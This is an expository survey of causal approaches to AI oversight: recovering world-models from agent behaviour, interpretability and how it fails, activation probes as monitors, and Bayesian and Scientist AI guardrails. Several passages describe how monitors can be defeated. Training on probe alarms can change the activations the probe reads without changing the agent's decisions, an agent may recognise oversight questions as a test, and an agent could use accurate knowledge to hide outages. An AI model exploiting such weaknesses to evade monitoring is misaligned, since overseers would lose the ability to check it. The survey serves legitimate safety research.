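| Training steps | Mean error, depth 10 | Mean error, depth 50 | Mean error, depth 600 |
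|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, yet the average errors were still small for the well-trained agents. The test was easy, though, because these agents had an explicit world-model and chose between goals by calculating with it, so the algorithm was recovering something the experimenters had built in. Most of the remaining error probably comes from the agents' own world-models. Ten thousand random steps give about 100 observations of each action in each state, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is off by about 0.03 on average.

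If the agent is competent, the model that the algorithm recovers must be close to the truth, so the overseer learns about the world. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm also works on an agent that is merely consistent, meaning that its choices would be good if its own model were true. It then returns the agent's beliefs, including the false ones. This second case seems more useful for oversight, because an overseer who knows the domain can look for places where the agent is wrong. In a domain that the overseer doesn't understand, a surprising answer could be either a discovery or a mistake.

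### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never randomises and always knows what state it is in. Few real agents satisfy either condition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though with some drawbacks.

A randomising agent can press either button when asked the same question, so the overseer has to ask each question many times to find out which one it presses more often. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could toss a coin on every question and reveal nothing. The error still shrinks as goals get longer, but the bound on it is looser. In the outage example, with 50 attempts and a failure rate of 10%, the bound grows from 6 percentage points to about 10.

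When states are hidden, the agent's opening choice of button still reveals the true probabilities, even if every state looks identical to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the test goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as often as the goal requires, even if it never knows that it has. Only the opening choice takes skill, and the agent must know the probabilities to choose well. The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals mention only what the agent can observe, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere can be optimal while knowing nothing about the underlying states. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for slowness might break the result. Most tasks that people give to agents have some such penalty, and people usually judge success by what they can observe, so the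 extension applies to fewer practical cases than its title suggests.

Cifuentes also shows that simple questions are enough. The original proof uses goals that combine a huge number of sequences, one for every order in which the outages could fall, while his goals combine only two. For the release agent, the overseer could offer a choice between betting that the next tested risky release causes an outage and betting that the next s such releases all go well. If the true probability of an outage is 20%, an optimal agent prefers the run of successes up to s = 7 and the single outage from s = 8. From that switch alone, the overseer can place the probability between 18.8% and 20.3%.

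### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

All these results assume that the overseer can ask the agent whatever questions are needed. More often, an overseer has only a record of the agent's behaviour in one environment and wants to predict what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot et al., 2025) assumes that a world-model guides the agent and derives bounds on what it might do in an environment where nobody has observed it.

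An example with invented figures shows why the release agent's competence does not settle the question. Suppose the agent again cannot see whether a release is risky, but can see whether it is marked urgent. 40% of releases are urgent, and 60% of the urgent releases are risky, compared with 10% of the others. The agent tests only the urgent releases, which is optimal. The company then abolishes urgent releases and puts every team on the ordinary schedule.

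| What the agent believes | Risky releases it expects after the change | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing makes releases risky | 10% | Tests nothing |
| Managers mark risky releases as urgent | 30% | Tests everything |

Both beliefs fit the log perfectly, and the agent has the same goal and the same flawless record under either one. An overseer who has only that record cannot tell whether the agent will test every release or none.

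Hidden common causes allow intermediate beliefs as well. The change makes no difference to releases that would not have been urgent anyway, so at least 6% of all releases will still be risky. The 40% that would have been urgent could all turn out safe or all turn out risky. Any figure from 6% to 46% is consistent with the log, and the agent's 23% threshold for testing falls inside that range. The range can still be enough to predict what the agent would do. If the agent lost 20 points for an outage instead of 10, its threshold would be about 4%, which is below the whole range, so it would test every release under any belief that fits the log.

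This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's result, which assumes an agent that performs well after every change, including this one. But nobody knows in advance whether a given agent meets that condition. An agent trained only on the company's log could not have learned whether rushing causes risk, so its belief about this depends on the assumptions its training method favours. Richens and Everitt argue more generally that a machine learning method that adapts to new conditions without data from them must solve a causal discovery problem, which may have no solution without extra assumptions.

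Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal in its present environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. If server load and error rates always rise together, the agent can plan well knowing only this correlation, but if engineers cap the load, it needs to know whether load causes errors. To predict how the agent would respond to such a change, the overseer has to make the change on a small scale and watch, or ask the agent what it would do and hope the answer is accurate.

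### What an overseer would need

To use any of these methods, an overseer must already know what the agent is trying to achieve. In the team A example, a switch at 46% meant a belief of 50% only because an outage was worth 10 points to the agent. If an outage were worth 20 points, the same switch would mean that the agent thought only one in twelve of team A's releases was risky. Richens and colleagues place their method alongside planning, which works out a policy from a world-model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a goal from a policy and a world-model. Each of the three methods needs two of these components to find the third, but an overseer who is unsure of both the agent's beliefs and its goals has only the policy.

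The 2025 method handles this by assigning the goals, which works if the agent adopts them. A language-model agent is an obvious candidate because an overseer can describe a goal to it in words, but both experiments described here used small simulations without a language model. A language-model agent might reason its way to a sensible answer about a described bet, then rely on cruder habits when it ships releases. It might also recognise the questions as a test and answer accordingly. In either case, the recovered model would mispredict the agent's work even though it fit the agent's answers.

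Another obstacle is the number of questions the method requires. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With goals of 50 attempts, an efficient search needs about 6 questions for each combination, or 12,000 in all. An environment described by 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion states. The most realistic use of the method seems to be asking only about the few transitions that matter for safety, but an overseer would have to know in advance which ones those are.

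The method has a large advantage over looking inside the network because it needs only the agent's policy. Its guarantee also gets stronger as the agent gets better at long tasks. Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could use it to obtain world-models for domains that people cannot yet model, and then check an agent's plans against those models. But they say they have shown only that the policy encodes a world-model. The agent may not use anything like it when it plans. If the agent plans badly, it may also know things that its choices never show, and studying its internal activations might reveal them.

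Even a perfectly recovered model would not show what the agent wants. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is useful for any goal in the same environment. An agent that knows exactly which releases will cause outages can therefore use that knowledge equally well to prevent them or to hide them. If the agent chooses correctly whenever the overseer assigns it a goal, the overseer learns what the agent knows and that it can follow instructions, but not what it will pursue when the instructions leave it a choice.

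## Causal models of the computation inside a network

An agent's choices can show what its policy encodes, but not how its network computes those choices. An overseer with a copy of the network can study that computation directly, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Much of this work consists of changing something inside a network and observing the effect on its output.

A neural network works in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers, called activations, into the next. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as

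H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. This is already a structural causal model, with the input as its only background term. The researcher is much better off than the overseer with the release log, because they know every equation exactly and can set any variable on any input as often as they like. Confounding is not the problem here. The problem is that a large network has an enormous number of variables and none of them comes with a label. What people want is a causal abstraction, a much smaller model with variables they understand that responds to interventions as the network does.

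### Interventions on activations

The simplest intervention is ablation. The researcher sets an activation to zero or another fixed value and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If the output changes, the activation mattered on that input, but the change alone doesn't show what the activation represents.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. A common test uses a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so that the right continuation is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. The researcher also prepares a corrupted version of the sentence, then runs the network on it while copying chosen activations from the clean run. If g measures how strongly the network prefers the right name,

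recovery = (g patched − g corrupted) / (g clean − g corrupted)

If the preference is 4 on the clean sentence, 0 on the corrupted one and 3 after patching, the copied activations restore 75% of the behaviour.

An interchange intervention also copies activations between runs, but it tests a specific hypothesis about what they represent. The hypothesis is a small causal model, which this literature calls an algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b, stores S in some activation, and then adds c. The network outputs 6 on the input (1, 2, 3). The researcher runs it on (4, 5, 6), where the activation should hold 9, and inserts that activation into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the algorithm is correct, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12.

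An output of 12 does not establish that the activation stores a + b, because storing b + c would also give 12 (1 + 11), as would storing a + c (10 + 2). With (4, 0, 9) as the donor input, the three hypotheses predict 7, 10 and 15 respectively, so a single swap can distinguish them.

Researchers therefore run many swaps and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Suppose the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9. An activation that stores S scores 100%. An activation that stores the final total scores 10%, because the prediction is right only when the two inputs have the same c. An activation that no later layer uses scores about 7%, the chance that two random pairs of digits have the same sum.

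### Variables spread over several neurons

The general definition uses two translations. One, written τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm. The other, written ω, turns interventions on the algorithm into interventions on the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input and every permitted intervention I,

τ(network's state after ω(I)) = algorithm's state after I

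The strictest version requires each variable of the algorithm to have its own group of neurons, but networks often mix variables together. Suppose one neuron in the adding network holds 2S + c and another holds S + 2c, and the next layer adds them and divides by 3. On (1, 2, 3) both neurons hold 9, and on (4, 5, 6) they hold 24 and 21. If either neuron stored S, copying its value from the second run into the first would change S from 3 to 9 and the output to 12. Copying only the first neuron gives 11, and copying only the second gives 10, so neither stores S. But S can be computed from both neurons by doubling the first, subtracting the second, and dividing by 3. The researcher can compute S and c this way, change S from 3 to 9, and convert back, which sets the neurons to 21 and 15 and gives the predicted output of 12.

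Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, looks for such mixtures automatically.

1. The researcher picks an algorithm and a layer, and decides how many coordinates each of the algorithm's variables will get.
2. An alignment map, which is an invertible function, turns the layer's activations into new coordinates.
3. For each pair of inputs, the procedure swaps the coordinates assigned to a variable, uses the inverse of the map to get back to activations, and lets the network finish its run.
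4. Training adjusts the map, and only the map, so that the outputs come closer to the algorithm's predictions.
5. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that the training did not use.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | An input and the activations to switch off | The change in the output |
| Activation patching | A clean input, a corrupted input and the activations to copy | The share of the clean behaviour that returns |
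| Interchange intervention | A base input, a donor input, an algorithm and the activation that supposedly holds one of its variables | The network's output after the swap, to compare with the algorithm's |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | The results of many swaps | The share that match the algorithm |
| Distributed alignment search | An algorithm, a layer and many pairs of inputs | An alignment map and its accuracy on new pairs |

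Geiger and colleagues allowed only rotations as alignment maps. This restriction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores each variable along its own directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require variables to be stored this way.

### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction to linear maps. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

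- The possible inputs form a list, perhaps an infinite one, as texts and digital images do.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no information about the input gets lost.
- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
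- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the usual design for language models, meet the second with probability 1 when their weights are random and rounding is ignored. They concede that the third can fail in theory, but cite evidence that language models can produce nearly all outputs in practice.

The adding network shows why the theorem is true. Because the layer loses no information, a flexible enough map can recover the input (1, 2, 3) from the activations and calculate S itself. After the swap, the new coordinates combine S = 9 with everything else about (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces that combination, so the map can send it to any unused setting of the activations, including one that makes the network output 12. The third condition guarantees that such a setting exists. The map is therefore doing the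 algorithm's computation itself, and the same method would fit an algorithm that starts with b + c.

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. In the first, a small network received four short lists of numbers and had to answer yes if the first two matched and so did the last two, or if neither pair matched. The trained network was over 99% accurate. The main hypothesis was that it compares each pair separately. Interchange intervention accuracy fell substantially in the third layer when the maps were rotations, which seems to show where the network stores the comparisons. The fall disappeared with non-linear maps. The most complex map scored over 80% even on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%. For one algorithm, which begins by copying the first list, accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter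 and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the activations did seem to contain the list.

The second experiment tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, and they reached 100% on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

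The random models don't solve the task, so they violate the theorem's last condition. The problem therefore also occurs in cases the proof doesn't cover. If a method gives a perfect score to a network that can't do a task, a perfect score from that method is no evidence of how another network does the task.

Sutter and colleagues call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they can find any variable anywhere. Nobody has a principled way to choose a restriction between these extremes.

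### Restricting the map and testing it on new cases

The obvious reply is to use only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do. This is limited reassurance, because researchers who search with linear maps will mostly find linear variables. In the Pythia experiment, accuracy with linear maps rose as the model's own ability improved. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the map may have learned part of the task.

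Linear maps can also find variables that the network never computes. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the hypothesized variable. Suppose the adding network computes a + b + c in one step and stores the total in neuron A, which alone determines the output. Neuron B holds a copy of c that no later layer uses. The map can then define S as A minus B, which is 3 on (1, 2, 3) and 9 on (4, 5, 6). Swapping the second value of S into the first run leaves B at 3 and raises A from 6 to 12, so the output is 12, as the hypothesis predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted output, although this network never computes a + b on its own.

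In one of the paper's tests, a linear map more flexible than a rotation made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone failed to recover meaningful variables on tasks that needed more flexibility. So linear maps still involve a trade-off, though a milder one, between missing variables and finding ones that aren't there.

Another reply is that a good map should work on cases unlike those it was trained on. The maps in the theorem are extremely overfitted because they depend on knowing every input in advance. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on a different set, its accuracy was low. This test seems worth requiring for any published alignment.

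Testing a map on held-out inputs with familiar names is not enough, because the maps in the main experiments passed that test even on untrained models. No test on new inputs would expose the map that defines S as A minus B, because that map is right for all numbers. Other checks can catch it, such as ablating B and finding that the output stays the same. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network takes little compute and shows how much of the score is due to the map.

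### More than one explanation

Several explanations may fit the same network, even when the map is well-behaved. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one network can match several algorithms, and one algorithm can match several circuits (parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour) in the same network. Sun and Toneva conclude that a match is necessary for an explanation to be right but does not guarantee it.

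In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study representations in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. They prove that invertible changes within blocks, and reorderings of the coordinates, preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks, as long as the researcher keeps track of which block belongs to which concept. Any other invertible change breaks at least one such abstraction.

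Their example has two yes-or-no variables, x₁ and x₂. A new representation keeps x₂ but replaces x₁ with a variable that records whether the two differ. Setting x₁ to "no" now means copying x₂ into the new variable, so the value being set is no longer fixed but depends on the current state. Two researchers can therefore agree about a block's causal role even if they describe it in different coordinates, but they may disagree if one of them has mixed two blocks.

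Sun and Toneva try to avoid the problem by testing whether two networks share an explanation without stating what it is. They make variants of each network by disturbing components that the task doesn't depend on, which should leave the explanation unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If the activations resemble both about equally, the score is close to 1.

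They first tested this on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. On average, different sorting solutions scored 0.43 against each other, and sorting solutions scored 0.01 against counting solutions. On indirect object identification, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. An overseer might use such scores to study a small model in place of a large one. But making the variants requires already knowing which components the task doesn't depend on, and nobody knows this for most behaviours of a large model.

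### Stating the assumptions and the uncertainty

In causal inference, identification means showing that the available data and stated assumptions are enough to answer a causal question. In the release log, the overseer could identify the effect of testing only by assuming that riskiness was the sole confounder. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability researchers make causal claims without stating the assumptions behind them.

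Activation patching assumes that the patched components account for all the relevant causal routes, that the patch doesn't activate a route that is normally dormant, and that the score measures the behaviour of interest. Causal abstraction assumes that the search has found a real correspondence rather than a statistical artefact. Lin and Liu describe a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues in which the dormant-route assumption failed. Patching the apparently correct direction for a feature changed the behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. Wu and colleagues replied that such results may be artefacts of how Makelov's team evaluated the patches. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as a cause.

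Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers in the field. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None tested whether its causal claim could be false, though three did a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a good score on some measure as support for a causal claim without explaining why, and three more did so in part. The other two critiqued such measures.

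One person did all the coding for these counts, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts are weak evidence of how common the problem is. They also had two people code 30 papers, and again found no sections dedicated to assumptions. But these coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section, and they often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all. The argument doesn't depend on the counts, because Sutter and colleagues' perfect scores on random networks are enough to show that a good score cannot replace the assumptions.

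Lin and Liu propose a remedy from econometrics. A paper should state whether its claim is causal, how it identifies the effect, and under what assumptions. It should also test at least one of those assumptions and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

Asiaee addresses a separate weakness. Researchers usually report an accuracy without a margin of error. They also tend to watch the results come in, stop when the accuracy looks good, or search for failures, all of which can bias the reported figure. His method first requires the researcher to state which inputs and interventions the score averages over. It then gives confidence intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results, and that account for a deliberate search for failures.

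With a standard formula, estimating the adding network's accuracy to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 swaps, a number the researcher must fix in advance. Asiaee's preferred intervals often require far fewer because they adapt to how much the results vary. In one test on a network that reads handwritten digits, 64 swaps were enough to certify that a simplified version agreed with the original at least 90% of the time. A cruder method that also lets the researcher check the results repeatedly as they come in required 1,141.

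The same test shows why the choice of interventions matters. The simplified version kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each of those units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. These figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the swapping rule.

Asiaee says that his method solves the problem of estimation, not identification. If a random language model scored 100%, the method would correctly certify that score, but the conclusion drawn from it would be wrong.

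### Monitors that read activations

Many proposed monitors for AI systems rely on probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers between 2016 and 2019 used probes to catalogue a wide range of information in activations, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. They urge care in deciding what to conclude from the presence of information in a network.

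A probe on neuron B in the adding network would read c perfectly, yet B has no effect on the output. A probe on the release agent could also read information that the agent doesn't use. Suppose a probe can tell from the agent's activations whether a release is risky, but the agent decides whether to test a release by checking whether it changes the payment system. As long as nearly all risky releases are payment releases, the probe also predicts the agent's decisions well. If the company then starts shipping risky changes to its login system, the probe will correctly classify them as risky, so the overseer will expect the agent to test them, but the agent won't.

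A correlational probe, like conditioning on a log, is enough for forecasting while conditions stay the same. It may also be enough in new conditions if the overseer only wants to know whether the activations contain certain information, for example whether an agent that shipped a dangerous release had represented the risk. If the overseer wants to know what drives the decision, the probe must also pass an intervention test.

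For the release agent, the overseer could take the component of the activations that the probe reads, copy it from a risky release into a safe one, and see whether the agent runs the tests. Copying it from a safe release into a risky one should make the agent skip them. Changing the activations by the same amount in random directions should have neither effect. The study of agents that ask needless clarifying questions used a similar control. Researchers also use such interventions to test language models' reports about their own states, and to change whether a model behaves as though it is being evaluated.

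A positive result supports a causal claim only if the swap leaves the network in a state it could plausibly reach, doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway, and doesn't change other information along with riskiness. The third condition is a real concern here because a direction that separates risky releases from safe ones may also separate payment releases from the rest. The overseer can check for this by using risky login releases as donors. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the swap may miss a second copy of the information in the agent's network.

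The result can also go out of date. If the company penalises the agent during training whenever the probe raises an alarm, the monitor becomes a cause of the reward, as it did when the company scored the agent on flags. Training can then reduce the alarms by changing the activations that the probe reads without changing the agent's decisions. The overseer would have to repeat the swaps after each round of training to check whether the probe still reads anything the agent uses.

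## A world-model used as a guardrail

An overseer uses probes and activation swaps to learn about the agent. A guardrail instead uses a world-model to estimate the harm of each action the agent proposes, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The overseer doesn't have to understand why the agent proposed an action.

The estimate has to be causal. With a 10% threshold, a guardrail that had learned only the raw outage rates in the release log (13.5% for tested releases, 7.3% for untested ones) would block every tested release and let the untested ones through.

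### World-model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of designs that come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. Each design has three components. A world-model predicts what would happen after a given output from the AI system. A safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within that world-model, or bounds the probability that it does.

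They contrast this with safety cases based on testing, which hold only while conditions resemble those of the test. A self-driving car might cover a million miles without trouble, then do worse once human drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it.

A guarantee of this kind is only as reliable as its world-model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world-model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Trained black-box simulators rank near the bottom, causal models fully audited by human experts rank higher, and models formally verified against the laws of physics rank higher still. Engineers have built adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings are well understood. For systems that deal with people or the economy, developers may need machine learning to build the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human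 behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. This makes it harder to answer Worden's objection to guardrails that model only physical consequences.

Autonomous driving is an easier case. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes structural causal models of the environment, the context and the vehicle's own condition, which define when the vehicle can operate safely. Engineers would use them to trace hazards, derive safety requirements and monitor the vehicle on the road. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains why prediction alone is not enough. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers need to know how the risk changes when visibility gets worse or the sensors become less reliable. If human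 drivers slow down in fog, for instance, their accident records will understate the danger to a car that keeps its speed.

### The average hypothesis and the worst one

An overseer rarely knows which world-model is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what a guardrail can guarantee when several hypotheses fit the data. Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight, which Bayes' rule raises or lowers according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data. The result is its posterior weight.

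Suppose the release agent proposes to run a script that deletes old customer records, and the possible harm is permanent loss of payment data. The figures in this example are invented.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing uses the old records | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| A reporting tool reads them | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| The billing system depends on them | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

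The weighted average is 0.033, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 lets the script run. But the risk isn't 0.033 under any of the hypotheses, and if the third is true, the guardrail has approved an action with twelve times the permitted risk.

Bengio and colleagues propose two rules that put more emphasis on the worst case. The simpler rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its estimate of harm, then uses the estimate from the hypothesis with the largest product. In this example, that is the third hypothesis, whose estimate is 0.6, so the guardrail blocks the script. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough data this rule never underestimates the true risk. However, the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and it assumes independent observations from a fixed source. An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns doesn't provide such observations.

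The other rule does not make that assumption. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. It then takes the highest estimate of harm among those kept. The third hypothesis has 5% of the total weight, so if α is 0.05 or less, the rule keeps it and blocks the script. If α is 0.1, the rule discards it, the estimate falls to 0.01, and the script runs.

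The guarantee for this rule is that if

α < δ × (prior weight of the true hypothesis)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true risk at any time. If the true hypothesis started with a weight of 5%, a 90% guarantee requires an α below 0.005. That is manageable with three hypotheses. For a world-model that covers everything, a natural prior halves the weight of a hypothesis with each extra bit needed to write it down. A true hypothesis 100 bits long would then start with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be smaller still. A guardrail that cautious would have to heed almost anything the data had not flatly refuted.

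More evidence can lift the block. Suppose engineers run the script on a copy of the database, where it has the same chance of doing harm, and nothing goes wrong. The probability of the third hypothesis falls from 5% to 2.1%. After a second clean trial it falls to 0.8%, and a guardrail with α set to 0.01 would approve the script.

Whether the guardrail should have blocked the script depends on how much the overseer trusts the weights. If the weights are right, the probability of harm is 3.3%, and an overseer who chose a threshold of 5% has no reason to block the script. But the average is sensitive to small errors in the weight of the worst hypothesis. If that weight were 8% instead of 5%, the average would also exceed the threshold.

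### The cost of caution

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game. Each turn, the agent chooses among ten options, each described by ten yes-or-no features. The reward is the number of the option's features that are on a hidden list, plus noise. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, an explosion ends the game. The limit is deliberately close to the best option's average reward, so that the agent's aim conflicts with safety. A game lasts at most 25 turns, and the results are averages over 10,000 games.

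The experiment compared the two cautious rules with a guardrail that uses the average and one that was given the hidden list. With α near zero, the second cautious rule rejected almost every action, so explosions were few and reward was low. With α near one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The simpler cautious rule was about as conservative as the second rule with a low α.

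The experiment doesn't show that relying on the worst plausible hypothesis works better than averaging over hypotheses. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists with equal prior weights, so nothing is guaranteed unless α is below about 0.001. At larger values, the estimate overestimated the risk much more often than the guarantee required, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. When an action had a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it.

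Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%. If each of 25 actions carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. A threshold that seems strict for one action can therefore be far too loose for an agent that takes thousands.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. Some simple hypotheses fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful, so more data will not always help. The researchers suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent. Finding all the hypotheses that the second rule keeps is also computationally much harder than calculating the average.

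### From raw text to a guarded answer

To apply these rules, someone must compute weights over hypotheses about the world. In 2025, Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI, a design for a system that would approximate such weights. The nonprofit LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, is building it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the safety case, which is theoretical and includes no experiments.

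The design begins with contextualisation, which rewrites the training data so that every record is true. Most text becomes a record that a certain source said a certain thing on a certain date. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements count as facts. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. The data would record that the company said so and leave open whether the product is safe. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet full of pages claiming that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on them would learn to repeat the claim, while a model trained on contextualised data would learn only about the people who make it. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but don't give a procedure for doing it.

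A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate how probable a statement is in a given context. It starts from random weights, not from an existing language model. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might be relevant to the question. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages over several sets of these statements to get its answer. The Explainer doesn't need to be trustworthy, because the Predictor evaluates whatever it proposes.

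When a record says that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes of the claim. This is how the Predictor is supposed to learn about facts that nobody observed directly. Suppose 90% of a vendor's software patches are safe, and the vendor announces that a patch is safe for 95% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones. After an announcement, the probability that the patch is safe is

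(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80) ≈ 91%

The announcement is nearly worthless as evidence of safety, and a good Predictor would treat it that way.

The last stage is the scaffold, ordinary code that calls the Predictor and decides what to release. It contains the guardrail, which asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm H is if the scaffold releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. Both are questions about interventions. The guardrail withholds the answer if

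logit P(H | do(release)) − logit P(H | do(withhold)) ≥ threshold

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds. The same test can apply to an agent's actions. If the risk of losing payment data is 0.1% when nobody runs the deletion script and 3.3% when the agent does, the difference is 3.5. A threshold of 1 would block the script, even though this guardrail uses the average and not the worst hypothesis.

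Log-odds are a strange scale for this purpose. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block an action that raised the risk from 0.1% to 0.3% (a log-odds increase of 1.1) but allow one that raised it from 50% to 70% (an increase of 0.85). An overseer would probably also want to cap the probability itself.

The rule also assumes that withholding is the safe choice. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce another weakness. Blocking the patch leaves the vulnerability open, so inaction is also risky. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

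### Training without a stake in the outcome

A guardrail is useless if its world-model has goals and distorts its estimates to serve them. Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions available to a system. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with little goal-directedness and few affordances.

Consequence-invariant training is the main protection against the Predictor developing goals. It scores answers only by how well they match what a fixed dataset supports, and may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens in the world after someone uses its answers. In an influence diagram, no path would run from the Predictor's answer through the world to its training signal. The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but training does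 not reward it for causing them.

Developers can later record what happened and add those records to the data for a new training run, but they are not allowed to keep one saved version of the Predictor over another because its answers led to better results. That restriction seems hard to enforce outside the training code. A company that replaced its Predictor because customers disliked the forecasts would be selecting on consequences, even if its training code did not.

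Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition based on symmetry. A consequence-invariant Predictor must give the same answers after any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. It therefore can't favour one of two futures that such a relabelling swaps.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a marker that moves left or right along a number line and tends to move in whichever direction the Predictor forecasts. The two directions are otherwise alike, so the forecasts must be symmetric around zero. If the Predictor favours a move right at −3, it must equally favour a move left at 3. It therefore can't steer the marker to 5 from every starting point, because it would have to favour a move right at both −3 and 3. It could still steer the marker to zero, since favouring moves towards zero from both sides is symmetric. The protection covers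 only goals that break a symmetry, and Bengio and colleagues have not analysed how many dangerous goals do.

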